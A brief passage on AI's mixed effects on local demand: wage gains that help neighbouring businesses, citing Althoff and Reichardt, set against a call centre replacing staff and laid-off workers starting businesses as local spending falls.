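AI could raise or lower local demand. If it raises the wages of low-paid workers, as Althoff and Reichardt predict, their neighbours' businesses will gain customers. But if a call centre replaces its staff with AI, many of the laid-off workers may open small businesses just as people in the town have less to spend.
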